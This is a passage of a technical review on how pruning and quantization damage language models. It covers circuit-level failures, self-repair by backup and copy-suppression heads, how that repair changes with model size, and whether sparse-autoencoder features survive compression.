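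Pruning neurons hurt this task much more than pruning heads, as one would expect, because here the neurons carry out the comparison themselves. On the name task, they prepare information for the heads that make the final choice. The original model got 94.0% right. Removing 30% of the heads by magnitude lowered that to 66.1%, and removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude lowered it to 0.2%. The same pruning can therefore make one computation produce the wrong result and remove another.

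The study's claims about individual heads in this second circuit are less reliable. Only two of the six heads it lists appear in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. It labels one of the other four a "comparison" head, but that head is a negative name mover in the first circuit. The accuracy figures don't depend on these labels.

### Why multiple-choice scores survive

Pruned models often do well on multiple-choice tests but badly when they have to write an answer. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from two versions of Mistral 7B, a chat model and a retrieval model. The retrieval model finds relevant documents by comparing their vectors with the query's vector.

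| Average score | Original | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Multiple choice | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

On GSM8K's maths problems, the chat model's score fell from 48.4% to 36.2% without the attention layers and to zero without the MLP layers.

He and colleagues attribute much of this contrast to softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

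$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. If pruning changes each logit by $\Delta z_i$, the new probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\Delta z_i/T}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j/T}}$$

Each old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the change in its logit, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, because the factor cancels. Putting $q$ into the definition of KL divergence gives

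$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\, q) = \ln \sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j/T} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i\, \Delta z_i$$

For small changes, the logarithm is approximately the average of $\Delta z/T$ plus half its variance. The averages cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The variance is weighted by the original probabilities, so a change in a likely token's logit matters much more than the same change in an unlikely one's.

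He and colleagues derive similar approximations for cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$1-\cos(z,\,z+\Delta z) \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta z_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert^2}, \qquad 1-\cos(p,q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Here, $\Delta z_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $z$, and the weights $r_i$ are proportional to $p_i^2$. Only the first formula divides by the squared length of the logit vector, which is large when the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. A change that is small relative to the whole logit vector can therefore still substantially alter the probabilities.

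Suppose three tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 18, and pruning changes them to 19, 20 and 18. The cosine similarity between the two sets of logits is 0.999. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Their cosine similarity is only 0.65, and the second token is now the most likely. The KL divergence is 0.42, and the approximation gives 0.37.

He and colleagues examined Qwen-2.5-7B most closely and found the same pattern when they removed one layer at a time. Similarity stayed high in the residual stream and the logits, except at the first and last layers, but fluctuated widely in the probabilities. The formulas closely matched the measured changes.

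### Is softmax to blame?

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish that softmax causes the failures. Subtracting 19 from every logit in the example gives 1, 0 and −1 before pruning and 0, 1 and −1 after. The subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the cosine similarity of the logits falls from 0.999 to 0.5. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore come from using cosine similarity on logits, since it is affected by a shared offset that doesn't change the model's predictions.

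Softmax also never changes the ranking of the tokens, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would make the same choice directly from the logits. If it picks the wrong token, that token must already have the highest logit. Softmax can make a difference when the model samples from the probabilities.

The other parts of the explanation are more convincing. A multiple-choice test usually makes a single comparison among a few options, such as the tokens A, B, C and D. In the prompts He and colleagues examined, these tokens mostly had low probabilities, and their ranking often stayed the same even when the model's top choices changed. Retrieval doesn't use token probabilities.

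A written answer requires many choices, each of which affects the next. Removing eight attention layers from Qwen left its outputs fairly close to the original's at the first token, but they diverged sharply afterwards. Both models start from the same prompt, and once they write different tokens, they are no longer continuing the same text. If every token had a 1% chance of ruining the solution, only 13% of 200-token solutions would survive. (Real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, so this is only a rough picture.)

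In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on the same MMLU questions, changing only the form of the answer. When they compared the probabilities of the options, only the first few layers seemed essential. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and later layers also caused large losses.

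### Near misses and lost arithmetic

When a pruned model fails to write the right answer, that answer often still ranks near the top of its candidates. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then asked it questions about short passages in nine languages. They examined questions that the original model could answer both in writing and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but no longer write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth.

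Sampling recovered many of the correct answers lost under greedy decoding. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Smaller Qwen models more often also lost the ability to pick the right option.

Wen and colleagues describe these answers as "demoted, not erased". But the passages were in the prompt, so the test is weak evidence about whether pruning erases facts stored in the weights. Some of the failures may also be changes in wording. In their main example, the original model's answer for when the Azores were discovered is "around 1427", and the pruned model's is "the 15th century", which is less precise but not wrong. Adding one worked example to the prompt shrank the Arabic gap between the original and pruned models from 12.5 to 1.0 percentage points, perhaps partly because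 the example showed what kind of answer to give.

Other failures can't be explained by wording or by the length of the answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and compared the scores of the ten digits. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B caused substantial losses, and removing a quarter of the layers from each of three models lowered their average accuracy to 29%. These results conflict with He and colleagues' account, which implies that a single choice from a short list should survive pruning.

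The same weakness appears in longer solutions. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly and in fluent English, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Pruned models often produced repetitive or garbled text, but some of the sharpest drops in maths and coding scores occurred while the text was still mostly normal.

Retraining helped less with written answers than with multiple choice. Shrestha and colleagues retrained pruned models on answers the original models had written. One pruned Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests with written answers. Even when they retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, Llama's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. More extensive retraining might close the gap, but sampling more answers or changing the prompt probably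 wouldn't be enough.

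## Why can internal damage leave the output unchanged?

On the name task from the previous section, three name-mover heads supply most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Yet *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting all three changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Deleting both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate deletions added together.

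Such self-repair allows a compressed model to lose part of a computation and still get the same score.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer directly adds to it. The drop should have been at least as large as that direct contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

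"The Hydra Effect" tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts and measuring how much the later layers then contributed to the top token's logit. After an attention layer was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more, which the paper named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

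This model's developers never used dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching networks to compensate for damage by randomly switching off parts of them during training. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as repair. Removing many of the late-layer heads led to some repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes removing a head raised the logit.

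Some of this repair doesn't involve other heads or neurons at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the last normalization step divides by a smaller number. If the divisor changes from $s$ to $s'$, the right token's logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{s}{s'}-1\Big)z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta a$$

where $\Delta a$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose $z$ is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $s/s'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. It helps much less with a logit difference, because it enlarges the wrong answer's logit too. A 2% increase in a difference of 4 is only 0.08.

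### Heads that hold the answer back

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the name circuit's negative name movers on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", GPT-2's earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, copy suppression, accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect.

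On the name task, the right answer is itself a copied word, so the head lowers that answer's score too. When the name movers fail, the head has less copying to suppress and lowers the score less. Two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair on this task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are gone.

"Repair" may therefore be a misleading word. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ without any change in how the later component works.

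Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ opposes the signal even in an undamaged model. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the signal could reach fitted the line, and all seven had negative slopes.

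A linear relationship between loss and compensation matters for compression because rounding usually weakens a signal without deleting it. If the relationship also holds for rounding, backup components offset even a small loss in proportion to its size, without a complete failure. But Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task and selected components whose weights relate to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions they found may not be typical.

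Layers also oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral. One layer's contribution to the stream pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Strengthening the earlier layer's contribution increased the opposition.

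This might help explain Chen and colleagues' finding that rounding errors partly cancelled in Qwen3-32B. A layer that counteracts whatever the previous layer wrote would also counteract its errors. This pattern can't account for all self-repair, though, because GPT-2 lacks it but still has backup heads.

### Where the lost logits go

Gupta and colleagues worked out how much of the damage each kind of response offsets. They used the name task and targeted what they call retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its score. Let $m$ be the logit difference and $a_i$ the direct contribution of head or MLP layer $i$. Sort these components into the damaged heads $T$, the copy-suppression heads $C$ and all others, $O$. The damage then changes the logit difference by

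$$\Delta m = \sum_{i\in T}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i\in C}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i\in O}\Delta a_i + N$$

All the contributions use the original model's final normalization, and $N$ is the change that this leaves out. Call the first sum $-D$, where $D$ is the contribution lost. The second sum, $R$, is released suppression, and the third, $B$, is the net backup response. The harm at the output is $H = -\Delta m$, so

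$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The equation is true by definition, so it can't show why a component changed. It only shows where the missing logits went.

In the example from the second section, 4-bit rounding of ten heads in Pythia-410M, a small open research model, gave $D = 1.70$ and $H = 0.54$. The rest of the network therefore offset 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss. Deleting ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalization.

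The Pythia example used a deliberately bad quantizer, which stretched one side of the rounding grid to three times its normal range. The example shows that self-repair can occur after rounding, but not how much an ordinary 4-bit model depends on it.

### Do larger models repair less?

The Pythia family suits this question because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. Gupta and colleagues used six models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. The same number of heads contributes more in some models than in others, so the researchers deleted heads until each model had lost 0.5 logits before any repair. The smallest model repaired about 0.55 logits and ended slightly above its original logit difference, while the largest ended about 0.38 logits below its original.

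They then ran a second experiment on 2,000 new prompts. They fixed the deletions beforehand, aiming for a somewhat larger loss:

| Model | Lost, $D$ | Released suppression, $R$ | Backup response, $B$ | Normalization, $N$ | Harm, $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
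| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

Repair seems to drop abruptly rather than steadily as models get larger. The three smaller models repaired all of the loss, while 54–68% of it remained as harm in the three larger ones. The source of the repair also changed abruptly, since released suppression accounted for most of it only in the smallest model.

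To test whether the backup heads had protected the answer, Gupta and colleagues held those heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond to the damage. In a further test, they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed.

| Model | Harm, normal response | Harm, backup heads fixed | Harm, both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
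| 2.8B | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Harm rose in every model when the backup heads couldn't adjust. In the 12B model it rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all its attention heads had been only 0.07 logits. Large models therefore still have useful backup heads. Other heads may cancel much of the benefit by changing in the opposite direction, but the researchers have not tested this.

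In the 1B model, one head supplied nearly all of the backup response, yet fixing that head raised harm by only 0.10. Fixing the suppression heads as well raised it by a further 0.94. Apparently the suppression heads compensated when the backup head could not. If so, the first table shows near-zero release because the backup head had already restored the signal that the suppression heads act on, not because the model had no suppression to release.

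Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation for the trend. In the undamaged 410M model, the suppression heads remove about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference. In the 12B model they remove only 0.2, so there is less to release. Measured with the logit lens, the right name's lead peaks before the last layer and then shrinks in the four smaller models, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Perhaps small models overshoot and suppression corrects the excess.

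During training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together, but nobody altered one to see whether the other changed. The overshoot also depends on how it is measured. It disappeared from the average curves when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

Size may not be the deciding factor. All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less training per weight. Each size also had only one training run, and every prompt came from the same 30 sentence templates.

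### Rounding and pruning the heads

To compare quantized models, Gupta and colleagues used a much better rounding grid and rounded enough heads in each model to bring the loss as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The share of the loss that reached the output, $H/D$, rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In Meta's OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million weights to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

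Two of the Pythia models never lost as much as 0.5 logits. In the 2.8B model, even the largest loss, which came from rounding 170 heads, was below that. Sensible 4-bit rounding evidently does little direct damage to these heads, at least in some models.

The pruning results are mixed. The researchers deleted half of the eligible heads, using three random selections and three "unlucky" ones. The unlucky selections were those that removed the most of the top ten retrieval heads, out of up to 200,000 random selections searched. Average repair stayed positive with the unlucky selections but shrank as models grew. With the ordinary random selections, it was around zero and had no clear relation to model size. Pruning half the heads also removes many potential backups, and the losses were not matched across models, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of size than the earlier ones.

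All of these experiments left the copy-suppression heads intact, and the quantization experiments rounded only the retrieval heads. Real compression affects the whole model. It could damage the backups along with the heads they back up, or weaken the suppression heads and so raise the answer's score.

A pruning method that rates heads one at a time in the intact model could also easily delete backup heads first and appear to do no harm. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless head in any measurement of the intact model. In GPT-2 small, the best such measure separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the score to 0.941.

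### What an unchanged score can hide

If a compressed model's score hasn't changed, $D$ may be close to zero, or $R$, $B$ and $N$ may have offset a large $D$. The two cases can give different results at other model sizes, and on other inputs because repair varies so much between inputs. Someone who tested these deletions only on Pythia-410M would conclude that they were harmless, or even slightly helpful.

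A third possibility is that the damage is too small to change the answer. The undamaged Pythia models preferred the right name by about 4 to 5 logits on average, so losing 0.8 logits would change few answers even without any repair. These results therefore don't show that a large model's accuracy would fall without repair. GPT-2 XL provides better evidence that repair can keep answers correct. After the largest deletions, it still preferred the right name on average, but it would have preferred the wrong one if the rest of the network hadn't responded.

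### Why larger models usually compress better anyway

Most evidence from fully compressed models suggests that larger models withstand compression better, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression which is nearly harmless in small models can be harmful in large ones. When Zhou and colleagues quantized Qwen3 models to 4 bits, the smallest kept 70.8% of its above-chance score and the largest kept 98.1%. They also cite results for 3-bit GPTQ, which lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.71% to 59.18%, but lowered that of the 70B version only from 78.99% to 77.01%. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports the same tendency for pruning. Removing half the weights reduced accuracy almost not at all in the largest models, one of which was from the OPT family.

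The most direct comparison is *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), which also used Pythia. It fitted a formula to the increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) after GPTQ quantization at different sizes and stages of training:

$$\Delta L \approx 0.017\,\frac{T^{0.525}}{n^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

$T$ is the number of training tokens, $n$ is the number of weights outside the embeddings, and $P$ is the number of bits. With the same training text and precision, increasing the number of weights from 410 million to 12 billion roughly halves the damage.

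These findings are compatible with weaker self-repair in large models. Gupta and colleagues gave every model about the same loss $D$, which removes any advantage a large model has from losing less to begin with. Suppose rounding makes the relevant heads lose 1.0 logit in a small model and 0.3 in a large one. If 55% of that loss reaches the output in the small model and 91% in the large one, the large model repairs a smaller share of its loss but still loses less at the output, 0.27 logits compared with 0.55. Zhou and colleagues did find that larger models tended to add less error in each layer, although they measured the error in the whole vector and not in one logit difference.

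The advantage of size also depends on how much text the model was trained on. In the formula above, doubling the training text increases the damage by about 44%. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) likewise found that more training text made models of every size more sensitive to compression, and that larger models lost less when the amount of text was fixed. Compression can therefore be especially damaging to a small model trained on a lot of text for its size.

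*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports an exception, in which a standard transformer with 730 million weights lost more accuracy under quantization than one with 194 million, though that comparison covers only two sizes. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) traces much of the variation in how well models tolerate quantization to the learning rate, which sets how large each training update is, and to other training settings. Quantization error and ordinary loss diverged once the learning rate fell, largely regardless of how much text the model had seen. Two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, may therefore tolerate rounding differently.

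## Do the model's features survive compression?

Compression can make the concepts a model represents less distinct even when all its heads and layers still work. Researchers look for such changes in the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. They usually train an SAE on the original model, so anyone who applies it to a compressed copy assumes that the copy still has those features.

One way to check is to run the same text through both models, apply the original model's SAE to each, and compare how strongly each feature activates on each token. The other is to train a second SAE on the compressed model and look for features in the two SAEs that point in nearly the same direction.

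The two methods can disagree. Suppose compression rotates the direction for "food" by 30 degrees. The old SAE picks up a weaker, noisier signal, but a new SAE could find the rotated direction. Its cosine with the original direction is 0.87, which most researchers would accept as a match. The new SAE might also split "food" into separate features for fruit and meat, which would leave the old feature without a match even if the model had lost nothing.

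### One dictionary for both models

Duan used the first method in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. The study applied plain rounding to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and measured the correlation between each feature's activations before and after rounding. Duan classed a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

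Say a feature's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 2, 0, 4 and 0 in the original model, and 0, 1, 1, 0, 3 and 1 in the compressed one. The average is still 1 and the peak is still on the fifth token, but the correlation is 0.87, so the feature counts as degraded. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sigma_{\text{feature}}^2}}$$

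where the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the original activations. A correlation of 0.9 then means that the noise is about half as large as the feature's own variation, and 0.5 means that it is 1.7 times as large. Correlation ignores overall strength, though. A feature that became half as strong on every token would still score 1.

These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

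| Bits | Change in perplexity (%) | Survived (%) | Degraded (%) | Damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 7 | −5.6 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 6 | +4.0 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0 |
| 5 | +17.7 | 27.7 | 66.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 | +46.1 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 54.7 |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had degraded. Pythia-70M's features declined similarly, with 62.4% surviving at 6 bits and 14.5% at 4 bits.

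The percentages depend on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 80.1% of Pythia's features would survive with a cutoff of 0.8, and 44.4% with a cutoff of 0.95. Duan used a single rounding step for all the weights that feed each output, which is cruder than the usual method of giving each group of 128 weights its own step. An ordinary 4-bit model therefore probably keeps more of its features than the last row suggests.

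The perplexity figures are harder to trust. Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 458 before any rounding, while Pythia-70M, about a thirtieth of its size, had about 68. Gemma's figure is high partly because the blocks of text were short, but it was still 46 with longer ones. One possible cause is a missing marker at the start of the text. Gemma models rely on this marker, and *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* included it. Whatever the cause, an improvement from 458 to 433 is weak evidence about a model that works normally. Pythia's perplexity rose with every step down in precision, so the claim that perplexity can improve while features degrade depends on Gemma alone. The Gemma activations came from the same pipeline, so the problem may also affect the feature results.

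### Weak features fail first

Duan's predictor used four simple statistics from the original model to estimate which features would survive 6-bit rounding. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, it ranked the survivor higher 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma. The best single clue was a feature's peak activation. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. We would expect this from the formula above, because the same amount of noise matters less to a strong feature.

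The predictor gave the most weight to rarity, and rarer features survived better. Much of this may be arithmetic, because the predictor also took account of each feature's mean activation over all tokens. If two features have the same mean, the rarer one must activate more strongly on average when it is active. Rare features did somewhat better even without adjusting for mean activation. But Duan left out every feature active on at most one token in a thousand, which excluded more than half of the 16,384 features in Gemma's SAE.

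Duan also pruned the smallest 16–18% of the weights, enough to bring perplexity close to its 6-bit level. The two methods damaged largely the same features. Duan ranked the features by how much correlation they had lost under each method, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in both models. In Gemma, rounding pushed 48.7% of the features below the cutoff and pruning pushed 61.4%. The overlap between the two groups was 0.79, the highest value possible for groups of these sizes, so practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

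This probably isn't specific to rounding or pruning. If any kind of noise removes weak features first, two unrelated disturbances will produce the same ranking. Adding random noise of the same size would test this explanation. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers* ran that test for facts and found that noise removed the same kind of facts as rounding the activations.

### Separate dictionaries and shared seeds

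In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used the second method. They pruned three models with 1 to 2 billion weights and trained new SAEs on each version. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning. With 30% of the weights removed, 79.4% of Gemma 2 2B's features survived under Wanda and 21.3% under magnitude pruning. For Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 66.9% and 52.1%.

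Rare features survived best, which was the most surprising result. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The pattern held in nearly all 17 conditions. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to affect them.

These numbers have a serious problem. When the researchers trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points (seeds), only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched. It would be very strange if a pruned model's SAE resembled the original's far more closely than a second SAE of the original does. Borobia and colleagues treat the large gap as evidence that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

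A more likely explanation is that both SAEs in each comparison started from the same random weights. The paper describes seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between conditions, which suggests this but does not quite confirm it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) raise a similar possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They report that all the SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from one seed, and they suspect that the matches another group found between those SAEs depend on this.

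A match rate of 1–4% between seeds is also unusually low. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features matched in a small Pythia model and 30% in Llama 3 8B. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the rate fell from 91.8% for an SAE with 512 features to 54.5% for one with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose, who trained on 8 billion tokens, found that longer training increased the overlap. Borobia and colleagues reused activations from only 1.5 million tokens, so perhaps many of the features they trained never moved far from their random starting directions. That would explain why SAEs trained from different seeds hardly match and those trained from the same seed match so well.

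It could even explain the result about rare features. These SAEs keep only the 64 strongest features for each token, and training adjusts mainly those. A rare feature therefore gets few adjustments and stays close to where it started in both SAEs. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from different seeds and found that the features with no match in any other SAE included the rarest ones.

Shared starting points can't fully explain the match rates, because the rates fell as pruning increased, and fell faster with magnitude pruning. They therefore also reflect how much the activations changed. The ranking of the two methods is more credible than the percentages. A better test would compare an SAE trained on the original model with one seed to an SAE trained on the pruned model with another. Borobia and colleagues trained at least three seeds per condition, so they may already have the SAEs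 needed for this test.

Even then, a missing match would not prove that information was lost. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which don't reappear across seeds still lie in regions of activation space that do reappear. Different SAEs seem to divide the same region in different ways.

### Rare features and rare facts

Rare facts do not survive compression well, even though rare features may. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits. With the best settings, the models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that only one of them had learned as a fact that all four had learned.

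*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define. It suggests that a single feature remains usable when blurred, but a precise meaning fails first because it requires many features at once. If a definition needed ten features and each independently had a 95% chance of being good enough, all ten would be good enough only about 60% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a model's internal states.

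### Do surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues found that features that survive pruning affect a model's predictions about as much as features that don't. They compared the 100 best-matched features of each model with the 100 worst-matched. For each feature, they passed the residual stream through the SAE, set the feature to zero, put the reconstruction back into the model, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The largest difference between the two groups in any model was 1.2%.

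They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance, but the experiment probably couldn't have detected a difference. Their SAE for this model failed to explain 37% of the variance in the activations, so inserting its reconstruction would change the predictions a lot even if no feature were removed. A KL divergence of 0.7 is also implausibly large for one feature out of 9,216, when only 64 are active on any token. Most of it presumably comes from reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. They could have isolated the effect of each feature by first measuring the effect of the complete reconstruction.

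### When does an old SAE still work?

Training a new SAE for every compressed copy takes a lot of compute. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested whether it is necessary. The researchers used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma-2-2B and compared the original SAE for layer 12 with one trained on the pruned model. The original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and the new one explained 88.3%. When they used the SAEs to try to change one attribute of a city or a Nobel laureate without affecting others, neither SAE was consistently better.

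Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, offer a theory of when this works. If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, an input $x$ changes the layer's output $h$ by $\delta = \Delta W x$. Assume that the SAE, $f$, never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor $L$. Its reconstruction error is then at most

$$\lVert h' - f(h') \rVert \le \lVert h - f(h) \rVert + (1+L)\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

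where $h' = h + \delta$. The activation itself moves by $\delta$, and its reconstruction moves by at most $L$ times as much. On average, the squared size of $\delta$ is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \lVert \Delta W v_i \rVert^2$$

The $v_i$ are the main directions of the layer's inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared size of the inputs along $v_i$. Removing a weight therefore does more harm if the inputs are large in the direction it acts on. Magnitude pruning treats every $\lambda_i$ as equal. Wanda accounts for the size of each input, and SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs.

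The researchers removed half the weights from each of four models without retraining the SAEs. The table shows results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. The first score measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The second measures how well removing selected features eliminates an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The third measures whether removing the features for one topic leaves other topics unaffected.

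| Pruning method | Predictions preserved | Association removed | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

With magnitude pruning, the reconstruction score drops by only 2.5%, but the other two scores drop by 57% and 79%. Someone who checked only reconstruction would wrongly conclude that interventions on the features still worked.

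The theory correctly predicts that magnitude pruning does the most damage. It also implies that SparseGPT should do the least, but on Gemma-2-2B as a whole, Wanda beat SparseGPT on eight of nine measures. The theory gives only an upper limit on the error, so it can't guarantee how the methods will rank.

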